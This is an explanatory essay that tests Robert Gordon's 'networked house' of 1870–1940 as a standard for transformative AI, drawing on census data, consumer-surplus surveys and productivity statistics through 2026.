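# Robert Gordon's networked house (1870–1940) as a standard for transformative AI

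## The American house in 1870 and in 1940

*The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), by the Northwestern University economist Robert J. Gordon, is a history of the American standard of living since the Civil War. One chapter follows the ordinary house from 1870, when it had no link to any outside supply, to 1940, when by Gordon's account most houses were "networked", meaning they had electricity, gas, a telephone, running water and a sewer connection. That change has since become a standard for judging newer technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). By this standard, a technology is revolutionary if it alters ordinary life about as much as those five connections did, and Gordon expects AI to fall short.

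In *The end of economic growth*, an extract from the book, Gordon (2016) argues that some inventions are more important than others. A cluster of important ones, led by electricity and the internal combustion engine, arrived late in the nineteenth century. Gordon calls them the Great Inventions and credits them with a "special century" of American growth, 1870 to 1970, that he thinks nobody can repeat. He grants that progress since then has been dazzling in entertainment, communications and computing, but finds it much slower in food, clothing, housing, transport and health.

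Gordon calls the gains "unrepeatable" because many of them have a ceiling. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, gave three examples. Travel sped up from the pace of the horse and the sailing ship to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and has not sped up since. A family moves from an outhouse to an indoor toilet only once. Once central heating and air conditioning keep a house at the same temperature all year, its temperature control cannot improve much further. These limits are hard to dispute, but they show only that each gain runs out. Whether another cluster of gains of the same size could follow is a forecast that the history of the house cannot settle.

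### What each connection replaced

Running water probably made the largest difference to a day's work. In 1870 a housewife carried in all the water for laundry and cooking and carried the dirty water out again. Gordon cites an estimate that the average North Carolina housewife of 1885 walked 148 miles a year while carrying 35 tons of water, or about 700 yards and 190 pounds a day. The estimate is weakly sourced. It goes back to an 1886 survey by the North Carolina Farmers' Alliance, and Gordon took it from a 1982 book by the historian Susan Strasser. It presumably describes farm wives in one southern state, though three in four Americans then lived outside any town of 2,500 people. Working-class families in town and country bathed in a tub in the kitchen, some of them once a month. The number of municipal waterworks grew tenfold between 1870 and 1900. Gordon dates the arrival of running water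 and indoor plumbing in the cities to between 1890 and 1930, and thinks no other event did more to liberate women.

The sewer replaced the outhouse and the chamber pot, and carried away the water that the new pipes brought in. Cities at first emptied their sewers into rivers, on the theory that rivers clean themselves. Pipes could therefore spread disease as well as remove it, which matters for the studies of mortality below.

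Electric light replaced candles and oil lamps, which had left rooms dim and smoky. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, the first commercial central power station in the country, opened in 1882 with 59 customers. Once a house was wired for lighting, it could also run appliances, and by 1940 more than half of urban homes had a refrigerator.

Gas replaced some wood and coal fires, first for cooking and much later for heating. In 1870, only the space near the hearth or stove was warm. People took heated bricks to bed, and somebody had to bring in the wood or coal and take out the ashes.

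The telephone let a household reach a doctor, a shop or a relative without leaving home. Long-distance calls remained expensive. In *The End of Modern Economic Growth as We Know It*, a review of the book, Dormois (2017) notes that three minutes between New York and London cost $18.50 in 1940, or $312 in 2017 money. Dormois also points out that individuals got these comforts only because somebody supplied them collectively. A family that wanted running water, for example, had to wait for the main to reach its street.

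### How many houses had all five

Gordon's 1940 percentages cover only urban homes. Rural areas held 42 per cent of all housing units that year, according to a housing history that HUD, the federal housing department, distributes. The national and farm figures below come from the census.

| 1940 | Urban homes, from Gordon | All homes | Farm homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | nearly 100% | 78.7% | 30.8% |
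| Running water | 94% (water and sewer pipes) | 69% | 17.5% |
| Flush toilet indoors | over 80% | 64.7% | – |
| Gas | 73% (heating and cooking) | 48.8% (cooking) | – |
| Central heating | 58% | 42.0% | – |
| Telephone | – | 36.9% | 25.0% |

The claim that most American houses were networked by 1940 fails because most had no telephone. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media*, 36.9 per cent of households had one in 1940. A networked house had all five connections, including a telephone, so no more than that share can have been networked. The true share was surely lower, since some telephone subscribers cooked on coal or electricity. The Census of Agriculture's *Specified Farm Facilities for the United States* reports 1.5 million farms with telephones. Excluding farms, roughly 41 per cent of homes had a telephone, which is still a minority.

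The telephone was also the only connection whose share of households fell. In a passage that Dormois quotes, Gordon remarks that the Great Depression did not unplug houses from the electricity, water and sewer networks. He rightly leaves out the telephone, which fell from 41.6 per cent of households in 1929 to 31.3 per cent in 1933 and did not pass half until 1946. On farms the decline lasted longer, from 38.7 per cent in 1920 to 25.0 per cent in 1940.

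The radio did more than the telephone to end isolation, although it could only receive and so could not be used to call a doctor. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Sixteenth Census of the United States 1940* (1943) found a radio in 82.8 per cent of homes and in 60.2 per cent of farm homes. Fewer than a third of farm homes had electricity, so at least a quarter of all farm homes must have had a radio that ran without it.

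Gas never became universal in American homes, because electricity could do the same jobs. The U.S. Census Bureau counted gas as the main cooking fuel in 48.8 per cent of homes in 1940 and as the heating fuel in only 11.4 per cent. Coal heated 55 per cent of homes and wood another 23 per cent, so even a house with central heating often had somebody shovelling coal in the cellar. The Bureau's *History and the Census* reports that 67.6 million of the country's 132.7 million occupied homes paid for gas in 2024. Requiring all five connections would exclude many comfortable American homes today, so the five make more sense as a description of what changed than as a checklist.

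The more serious correction to the picture of the networked house is that farms lagged behind towns. Four in five farm homes had no running water in 1940, so farm households were still carrying water in buckets, the most quoted fact about the house of 1870. Region and race mattered as well. In about ten states, around 70 per cent of homes or more lacked complete plumbing, meaning hot and cold piped water, a bath or shower and a flush toilet, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables*. Radios, which needed no pipe or cable, were in 87 per cent of white households and 43 per cent of nonwhite ones. By 1950 the farms were catching up, but 22.3 per cent of farm homes still had no electric light, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Heating Equipment and Type of Heating and Cooking Fuel*.

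So Gordon's house of 1940 is a city house, and the country as a whole reached that standard sometime after the Second World War. The direction and size of the change still largely hold, but it was slower than the 1940 date suggests. Electric light took 58 years from the opening of Pearl Street to reach just under four in five homes, and anyone who holds AI to the standard of the networked house should allow it the same amount of time.

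### Housework and deaths

Gordon claims that the connections, together with appliances, cut the long hours of laundry, sewing and preserving, and so opened the way for women to take paid work. He also claims that public waterworks protected families against waterborne disease. Historians and economists have tested both claims, and their results are less clear-cut than his account.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household technology had given housewives little free time. Other people had done many of the chores it eliminated. Men and boys had chopped wood and hauled fuel, and servants and laundresses had done much of the washing. The housewife now did the remaining work alone, while standards of cleanliness and cooking rose and women with washing machines did laundry more often.

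The economist Valerie Ramey supplied numbers for Cowan's argument in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009). She estimated hours of housework from old time-diary studies, in which people recorded how they spent their days, and adjusted for the kinds of household that kept the diaries. Women of prime working age did about six fewer hours of housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve fewer by 2005. Men's housework rose by thirteen hours a week between 1900 and 2005, and the average per person across the population rose slightly.

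The timing fits Gordon's argument poorly. Housework hours fell less before 1965, when most of the connections spread, than afterwards, when the connections were already in place and women were moving into jobs. In Dormois's reading, Gordon's book concedes part of this by acknowledging that housework stayed with women and that the jobs open to them until the 1970s were mostly in segregated "female occupations". But hours are a poor measure of relief. An hour beside a washing machine was easier than an hour at a scrub board, and it left the family with cleaner clothes. Later technologies can also change a household a great deal without giving anyone in it much more time.

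American life expectancy at birth rose from about 45 years in 1870 to about 72 a century later. In an interview with the journalist Fareed Zakaria, reprinted in Zeringue (2016), *Robert J. Gordon*, Gordon said that 22 per cent of babies died in their first year in 1890 and fewer than 1 per cent in 1950. The 1950 figure is too low, because Dormois reports the book's own count that falling infant mortality saved another 21 babies in every thousand between 1950 and 2010, so the 1950 rate must have been above 2 per cent. The fall is still huge, and Modica (2017), in *Productivity and progress*, a review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, points out that gross domestic product (GDP), the total of what an economy produces, leaves out most of its value.

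In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated how much clean water contributed to the fall in mortality in 13 large American cities in the early twentieth century. The cities began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years, so if clean water saved lives, deaths should have dropped in each city after its own change and not before. Cutler and Miller concluded that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in total mortality in those cities and about three quarters of the fall in infant mortality, which was the standard result for years.

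In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022), Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees reexamined the question using data from 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. They also accounted for other measures that cities took in those years, such as sewage treatment and bacterial standards for milk. They found that filtration still lowered infant deaths by roughly a tenth, but that none of the measures explained a substantial part of the decline in mortality. On this evidence, the main cause of the fall in infant deaths remains uncertain.

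Both studies examine water treatment at the waterworks rather than water piped into the kitchen, and neither puts a value on no longer carrying buckets. They still affect the standard for AI, because anyone who credits the networked house with most of the fall in infant deaths is asking AI to match one of the greatest improvements in human welfare on record. The standard is lower if the reanalysis is right, since the house itself then achieved much less.

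### What "transformative" means

People who write about advanced AI have their own standard, which they call transformative AI. The best-known definition dates from 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition concerns effects on society, so a system could meet it without thinking like a human being.

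Is the networked house a change of that order? Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found Karnofsky's definition and its rivals too vague to answer such questions and proposed three grades. All three require "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. The grades differ in how broad and how extreme the change is:

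- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life and society. The historical analogues are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and a telling sign is a rise in productivity across the economy.
- Radically transformative AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

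The definition that mentions electricity uses the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, one that starts out with much room for improvement, comes into wide use for many purposes, and has spillovers, which include making other inventions possible. Electricity is the usual example, since it powered lamps, refrigerators, lifts and factory motors. The computer is another. Nuclear weapons are not general-purpose technologies, however large their effects, because those effects stayed within a few domains.

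Judging by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples, the networked house belongs with electricity in the grade called simply "transformative", below the industrial revolution. They say that electricity and the combustion engine did not by themselves change the measures of human well-being as the industrial revolution did. If so, AI could equal everything that happened to the American house and still not meet Karnofsky's definition, and an AI that fell short of the house would not meet it either.

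That ranking depends on taking electricity alone. Gordon's house got its water, gas, sewer and telephone in the same few decades, and life expectancy rose by more than twenty years over the special century. That looks like a shift in the basic measures of well-being. Gordon reverses the ranking, holding that the industrial revolution that began in 1870, with electricity, the engine and indoor plumbing, mattered more to the standard of living than the earlier one of steam and railways. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave some room for this view, since they observe that radical change has historically come from clusters of technologies and that AI may itself be a cluster. Electricity by itself fits their transformative grade, while the whole bundle of 1870 to 1940 sits close to the radical one. How close depends partly on what caused the fall in infant deaths.

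Gordon compares new inventions with older ones, and does not seem ever to have written down a formal test that AI could pass or fail. According to *The New Economy in Historic Perspective*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, he was already comparing computers and the internet with five "great inventions" around 2000, and judging that they fell short. Those five are technologies and industries, including engines and chemicals, and are different from the five connections of the house. In the 2016 book, Gordon devotes a chapter to whether future innovation can match the Great Inventions, but again sets no threshold for doing so.

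Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School and a critic of Gordon's forecast, came closest to turning the comparison into a test. In his review of *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he admired the history but thought the forecast hasty. He noticed that Gordon was looking for innovations that change what people consume, how they spend their leisure and how businesses run, across the whole economy and all at the same time. Gordon found that information technology had not done this. Greenstein thought the commercial internet clearly had, and for a sustained period. The two economists could apply the same implicit test to the same technology and disagree because the test does not specify how much change is enough.

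## What people would give up, and what AI has changed at home

Another way to compare technologies is to ask people which one they would rather lose. In his 2012 paper, Gordon described an imaginary choice between two bundles:

- **Option A.** You keep the electronic technology of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop that can reach Amazon, and you keep running water and indoor toilets. You cannot use anything invented since 2002.
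- **Option B.** You get everything invented in the decade up to 2012, including Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, but you lose running water and indoor toilets. You carry the water in and the waste out, and at three on a rainy morning you walk to the outhouse.

Gordon reports that audiences usually laughed because Option A was so obviously better. He had not tried the question on 15-year-olds, who he thought could not imagine life without Facebook or without a bathroom.

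The laughter supports Gordon's narrow conclusion that one late-nineteenth-century invention matters more to people than ten years of portable gadgets. It does not show that plumbing matters more than computing, because people who choose Option A keep the computer, the web, email and the mobile phone.

The choice also compares the total value of one thing with the value of the latest addition to another. Economists have long explained the difference with water and diamonds. Water is worth more in total because nobody can live without it, but one more litre is worth almost nothing to someone with a tap. Option B removes all of a household's running water, while Option A removes the iPad and leaves a laptop that does most of the same jobs. Growth consists of additions, and plumbing adds little to American growth now that nearly everyone has it. People could therefore choose plumbing over a new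 technology even if that technology were improving life faster than anything else. If Gordon's cut-off were 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, most people would presumably still choose plumbing.

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, avoided the mismatch of periods by comparing two lifetimes. In *Will our children really not know economic growth?* (2016), his review of Gordon's book for Prospect, he described a grandmother, born around 1900, who saw flush toilets, electric light and central heating go from luxuries to things everybody had. She would have been "at sea" in her girlhood home, while Summers thought he would miss relatively little in the house where he grew up.

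The economist David Henderson replied on Econlib with ten things he would miss if he went back to the house in Manitoba where he lived until 1967. It had one bathroom, one telephone and a washing machine with a wringer, and the family made at most ten long-distance calls a year. Several of the ten, such as the automatic washer and the dishwasher, came out of Gordon's special century but reached Henderson's family late. The result of Summers's test therefore depends on how well equipped the childhood home was. The test also covers only the inside of a house, so a technology that transformed offices or laboratories would hardly affect the result.

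### Phones without plumbing

The technology writer Kevin Kelly denied that Option A was the obvious choice. In *The Post-Productive Economy*, an essay on his site The Technium, he described three-storey farmhouses in remote parts of Yunnan, in south-west China. They were larger than most middle-class American homes but had no running water, grid electricity or toilets, not even outhouses. The families still had mobile phones, which they charged from solar panels, and accounts on the Chinese versions of Twitter and Facebook. Kelly argued that these families, and perhaps billions of other people, had faced Gordon's choice in real life and taken Option B.

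Gordon answered in a January 2013 letter, which Kelly published. He wrote that phones are cheap, while a toilet is useless until pipes for fresh water and sewage reach the neighbourhood. He also noted that ordinary mobile phones already existed in 2002, so anyone who chose Option A could keep one.

A family can buy a phone by itself but not a water main, so its purchases partly reflect what was on sale and at what price. Similarly, far more American farm families had a radio than running water by 1940, but this is little evidence that they valued the radio more.

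Kelly's argument is partly right. An outhouse needs no pipes, and a family that could put up a three-storey house could surely have built one. But that is evidence about outhouses, and the choice Gordon posed was about indoor toilets and running water. The families Kelly described also used social networks of a kind that hardly existed in 2002, so Gordon went too far in treating their phones as 2002 technology.

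### What payment people would accept

Economists have tried to measure such values directly by estimating consumer surplus, the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would have paid $100 for a pair of shoes that cost $70 has a surplus of $30. GDP includes the $70 but not the $30, and it leaves out nearly all the value of a free service.

In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked each participant to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a set sum. The sum varied between participants from $1 to $1,000, and the share who refused each amount gave a demand curve. To encourage honest answers, the researchers carried out the choice of one participant in every 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. The median user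 wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, though the margins of error were too wide to show that the amount had fallen.

They then asked a much larger sample of American internet users about losing whole categories of service for a year, this time without real payments.

| Loss for one year | Median payment wanted, 2017 |
|---|---|
| All search engines | $17,530 |
| All email | $8,414 |
| All online maps | $3,648 |
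| All online video | $1,173 |
| All online shopping | $842 |
| All social media | $322 |
| All music streaming | $168 |
| All instant messaging | $155 |

These dollar figures are shaky. At $37.76 a month, Facebook alone comes to about $450 a year, more than the $322 for all social media. European students in a laboratory version wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for one month, several times what the Americans wanted for a year without any messaging. The samples differed, which explains some of the gap but probably not all.

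A ranking exercise in the same paper comes closest to Gordon's question. Participants saw small sets of losses, drawn from a list of 34 that included pay cuts, and picked the best and worst in each set. A year without toilets at home ranked as the worst loss, worse even than a $20,000 pay cut, while a year without any internet ranked as less bad than a $5,000 pay cut. This comparison is fairer than Gordon's because it covers the whole internet, not just its last ten years, and losing the toilet still ranked as much worse. The money equivalents are again doubtful, because a year without search engines and a year without meeting friends in person both ranked as less bad than a $1,000 pay cut. The order is more trustworthy, since the payment questions ranked the digital services in much the same way.

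Later work by the same group, Brynjolfsson's *GDP-B* (2025), compares AI with the networked house more directly. It presented very preliminary results from about 33,000 Americans who answered questions about hundreds of goods and services. Electricity and running water at home had the highest median values. ChatGPT's median was $25 a month, which Brynjolfsson compared to eating bananas or going to the museum.

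Adding up such values is harder. In the companion talk *GDP-B*, Nguyen (2025) put the surplus from 24 categories of digital goods at about $900 a month, or 18 per cent of average income. For traditional goods, Nguyen wondered whether the total lay "anywhere between infinity and almost zero". The total depends on what people are asked to give up. They would lose almost nothing by swapping one apple for another, and everything if they could buy nothing at all. No one can yet total the value of the networked house in this way and compare it with a total for AI.

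### The measured value of generative AI

The most detailed estimates for AI come from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American users of generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. Each person made a hypothetical choice between keeping these tools and giving them all up for a month in exchange for one of seven sums between $1 and $500.

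| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payment wanted, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median payment wanted, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The median is the payment at which half of the users would give up AI for a month. The mean is the area under the fitted demand curve up to $500, and multiplying it by the number of users and by twelve gives the annual surplus. In 2026, 12 per cent of users would not give up AI for $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 mean, and a higher limit would have raised the mean. So AI was worth a great deal to a minority and about $11 a month to the typical user. Nearly half of the sample used AI for work, so some of this value comes from work rather than home use.

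The level is uncertain here too. The July 2025 median for all AI tools together was far below the $25 that Brynjolfsson had reported for ChatGPT alone a few months earlier. Collis, a co-author, has reported an early sample in which 44 per cent of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for $1. Comparisons over time are safer, because any bias probably affects each survey similarly. The median has risen quickly from $0.52 in a small survey in December 2024. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, the group's tracking page, put the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the latest growth came from new users.

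Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card records covering 174 million American consumers and found that about 2.9 per cent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. Only 20 to 45 per cent of a provider's customers stayed for a year. Far fewer households would cancel their water supply in a year, but the comparison is a little unfair to AI because free versions exist and users can easily switch between rival services. Such strong competition also leaves users with more of the value as surplus.

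In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) gives a general answer to estimates of this kind. He accepts that GDP leaves out benefits of smartphones, but replies that it has always left out benefits of consumer inventions. He thinks the uncounted value of the inventions of 1870 to 1970, from running water to free entertainment on the radio, would "surely outweigh" that of the free internet services that arrived between 2006 and 2016.

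Gordon is probably right about the total value to consumers. People rank toilets, electricity and running water above anything digital, and AI is worth about $1,500 a year to its average user, well short of the $20,000 pay cut that people preferred to losing their toilets. But Gordon offers no estimate of his own, and he again compares a century of inventions with a single decade. The surplus per year of progress might be much closer, and nobody ran surveys in 1900 that could settle it. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* does cover a long period, but it counts only free content paid for by advertising and marketing, which includes AI but not running water or washing machines. It finds that counting this content would add 0.04 percentage points a year to GDP growth between 1929 and 1995, and 0.22 points between 2022 and 2025.

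### AI in the house by late 2026

AI has spread far faster than any of the five connections did. According to survey figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, 56 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric light took nearly sixty years to reach just under four in five homes. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) adds that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farms after the cities had it, and that the personal computer took 20 years to reach most homes. It also says the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two.

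AI spread this quickly partly because, as Appel and colleagues note, it runs on digital infrastructure that already exists. Nobody had to dig up the street or rewire the house. Radio is a better comparison than electric light because it did not need a new connection either. AI still spread faster than radio, which took two decades from the first commercial station to reach four in five homes. But more than half of AI users in the March 2026 survey described their use as rare or occasional, whereas a family with electric light used it every evening.

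Waikar (2026) describes research by Michael Blank of Stanford and colleagues, who found that households using ChatGPT became more productive at administrative and educational tasks and had more time for leisure. These households tended to be younger and wealthier, as the first homes with new technologies have been. One of Blank's co-authors points out in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* that most ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with work. The productivity evidence comes from internet browsing records, which can show that someone planned a trip more quickly but not who did physical chores such as laundry.

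A personal agent with access to a user's accounts can book a trip or place an order as well as give advice about it. These are household chores, and households in 1940 did many of them by telephone or post. The networked house changed this part of housework least. Its largest effects were on physical work, which software can do only through a machine that moves.

Robot vacuum cleaners have done one such job since the early 2000s. A general housework robot would have to cook, clean bathrooms and fold clothes in rooms that differ from house to house and are full of children, pets and clutter. In 2018 Gordon supported his doubts about robots by citing a 2015 contest whose winner took 45 minutes to do simple tasks, such as walking up steps and turning a valve, that would take a person ten minutes at most. That result is much too old to show what robots can do in 2026. Still, no robot yet has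 the place in ordinary American homes that the washing machine has.

If one gains that place, time diaries should show less time spent on housework, though rising standards of cleanliness could again use up some of the time saved.

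## The standard expressed as productivity growth

Gordon's case that nothing since has equalled the Great Inventions rests mainly on labour productivity, or output per hour worked. *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* puts its growth in the United States at 1.8 per cent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8 per cent from 1920 to 1970, and 1.7 per cent after 1970. In a 2018 paper, whose data give a slightly lower average after 1970, Gordon splits the later years into three periods:

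| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% |
| 1920–1970 | 2.8% |
| 1970–1996 | 1.5% |
| 1996–2006 | 2.4% |
| 2006–2016 | 0.9% |

Labour productivity can rise simply because workers have more machinery. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital together, so economists usually treat its growth as the measure of innovation. Gordon estimates that TFP grew barely a third as fast after 1970 as it did between 1920 and 1970.

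At 2.8 per cent a year, the pace of 1920–70, output per hour grows to about 4.0 times its starting level in fifty years. At 1.7 per cent, it grows to about 2.3 times. If the earlier pace had continued after 1970, an hour of American work in 2020 would have produced about 71 per cent more than it did.

How long the growth lasts matters as much as how fast it is. Gordon credits computers and the internet with the revival in productivity growth from 1996 to 2006, and thinks it ended because offices had by then finished reorganising around them. Ten years of growth at 2.4 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent would leave output per hour about 9 per cent higher. An AI boom of that size and length would fall far short of the productivity gains that followed electricity.

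### The house changed first

Productivity grew fastest between 1920 and 1970, later than much of the networking of the house. Waterworks, power stations and telephone exchanges spread through American cities between 1870 and 1920, when productivity grew at 1.8 per cent, almost the same rate as in the supposedly disappointing decades after 1970. By 1940 most city homes had electricity and running water, but thirty of the fifty years of fast growth were still to come. Judged by productivity figures up to 1920, electricity would have seemed no more revolutionary than the computer.

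If productivity grew at 2.8 per cent a year from 1920 to 1940, then output per hour multiplied by about 4.2 from 1870 to 1940, an average growth rate of only 2.1 per cent a year. Productivity in American businesses has grown at the same rate since 2019, on a somewhat different measure. So productivity growth was not remarkable in the seventy years that produced the networked house, and AI could match it without changing homes nearly as much.

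Part of the mismatch comes from what the statistics cover, and the rest comes from delay. Output per hour excludes both the unpaid hours of housework and what they produce. Running water spared housewives from carrying buckets, a large gain that did not raise measured productivity.

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. At first, owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this required new factories and managers who knew how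 to run them, and few owners would scrap a plant that still worked. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. The surge in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the Pearl Street station opened.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson apply the same reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. They contrast slow productivity growth with rapid technical progress, such as the fall in software's error rate in labelling photographs from over 30 per cent in 2010 to under 5 per cent in 2016. They think the most likely explanation is that companies have not yet reorganised to use the technology.

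Their later work on the "productivity J-curve" describes how such a delay can make measured productivity fall before it rises. Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours and make 100 units. One year they spend 10 of those hours redesigning their work around AI, so they make 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, because the statistics do not count the redesign as output. The next year the new arrangement lets them make 120 units in 100 hours. Measured productivity rises by a third, though the lasting gain is 20 per cent. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are investing and overstate it once the investment raises output.

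This mechanism is plausible, and electricity followed something like it. But the theory does not predict when the upturn will come, and until it comes, a technology that will raise productivity late looks much like one that never will. Gordon's explanation of the slowdown leads to a different forecast. As Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) summarise it, computers gave productivity a one-time boost before 2004, and growth has since been returning to a modest trend. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* that electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefits, and that AI should be much faster because using it requires no special equipment or skills. That is true of typing a question into a chatbot, but reorganising a hospital or an insurance company around AI is more like rebuilding a factory to use electricity.

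### How high the bar is

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, has predicted that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it has since the Civil War. In reply, Gordon took the foreseeable future to be 50 years and measured change by productivity. Output per hour had grown at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, so the same change in a third of the time would require growth of about 6 per cent a year.

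At 2 per cent a year, output per hour multiplies by about 19.5 in 150 years. The same increase in 50 years would require growth of 6.1 per cent a year. Gordon's table of international growth rates shows that output per hour in Japan and the "Four Tigers" of East Asia grew even faster between 1950 and 1970, at 6.7 per cent a year. He attributes this to reconstruction and to the late adoption of inventions that already existed. The United States would have to invent most of what it adopted, so the Asian example is weak evidence that it could grow at 6 per cent.

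The assumptions are easier to dispute. Gordon chose the 50-year period "for the sake of argument", and over a century the required rate would be only 3 per cent a year. He also takes "as much" change to mean the same multiple. If it meant the same absolute addition to output per hour, 1.3 per cent a year for 50 years would be enough, because the starting level is now much higher. Economists generally prefer multiples because an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. But Mokyr was writing about changes in life, and the history of the house shows that life and measured productivity can change at different times.

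*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, defines transformative AI as AI that enables a sustained rise in TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average.

By Gordon's estimate, TFP grew about three times as fast in 1920–70 as it did afterwards. Compared with the decades since 1970, the period just reaches the bottom of the range. If the historical average instead covers 1920 to 2020, the fast half raises it, the ratio drops to about 1.5, and the period clearly fails. The best half-century in American statistics is therefore a borderline case at most. This definition requires a much larger effect than electricity had, and AI could match Gordon's special century without qualifying as transformative.

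### The $400 bet

Brynjolfsson and Gordon have a bet on a much lower figure. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages over 1.8 per cent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser gives $400 to charity. They registered the bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, and Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's co-author and business partner, quotes the terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

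Gordon argued mostly from history. Productivity had grown by only 1.1 per cent a year in the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson needed that rate to rise by more than 60 per cent. Gordon accepts that AI will raise productivity, but told Marketplace that "it's not going to be a revolution". He said smartphones and apps had brought only modest gains, and doubted that AI could automate enough tasks at work to change overall productivity much. Brynjolfsson argued that AI is a general-purpose technology that affects almost every industry, that the pandemic had pushed firms to digitise sooner, and that the rising part of the J-curve was close. He has since added evidence from individual workplaces, including a study in which customer service agents who used AI became up to 34 per cent more productive.

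Brynjolfsson is well ahead in the bet. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), nonfarm business productivity grew at 2.1 per cent a year from the last quarter of 2019, one quarter before the bet begins, to the second quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6 per cent for the next quarter, which brings the average to between 2.1 and 2.2 per cent. Brynjolfsson will win if growth averages more than about 1.1 per cent a year from then to the end of 2029. For Gordon to win, growth would have to fall to the rate of the 2010s or below.

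The bet's result will be weak evidence of whether AI meets the standard of the Great Inventions. The bet's threshold of 1.8 per cent is far below the 2.8 per cent growth of 1920–70, and also below the 2.1 per cent that nonfarm businesses have averaged since 1947. A like-for-like comparison with 1920–70 would probably show a larger gap, because Gordon's 2.8 per cent covers the whole economy, including government, where measured productivity tends to grow more slowly than in business. The terms also do not mention AI, so Gordon could lose the $400 to Brynjolfsson for reasons unrelated to it.

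### Is AI in the figures yet?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson published "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible" in the Financial Times. Fortune (2026) reported that he put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.7 per cent. In his view the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve. Part of his evidence was that the government had revised job growth down by about 403,000, while GDP appeared to have grown at 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* pointed out that he also co-founded a firm that advises companies on AI.

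Later data weakened this argument. By August the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in nonfarm business output, which covers about three quarters of GDP, at only 1.3 per cent in that fourth quarter. It put productivity growth at 2.1 per cent for 2025 as a whole, or 2.5 per cent from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. The figure for 2024 was 3.0 per cent, so productivity grew more slowly in the year of the supposed take-off than in the year before.

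Productivity growth varied widely between quarters in 2026. The annual rate was first reported as 0.8 per cent in the first quarter, 1.4 per cent in the second and 3.6 per cent in the third. 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) reports that the second-quarter figure has since been revised to 2.1 per cent. Growth over a whole year is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that productivity rose 2.1 per cent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, almost exactly the average since 2019. Productivity has clearly grown faster this decade than it did between 2007 and 2019, when it rose 1.5 per cent a year, but it has not clearly sped up since AI came into wide use.

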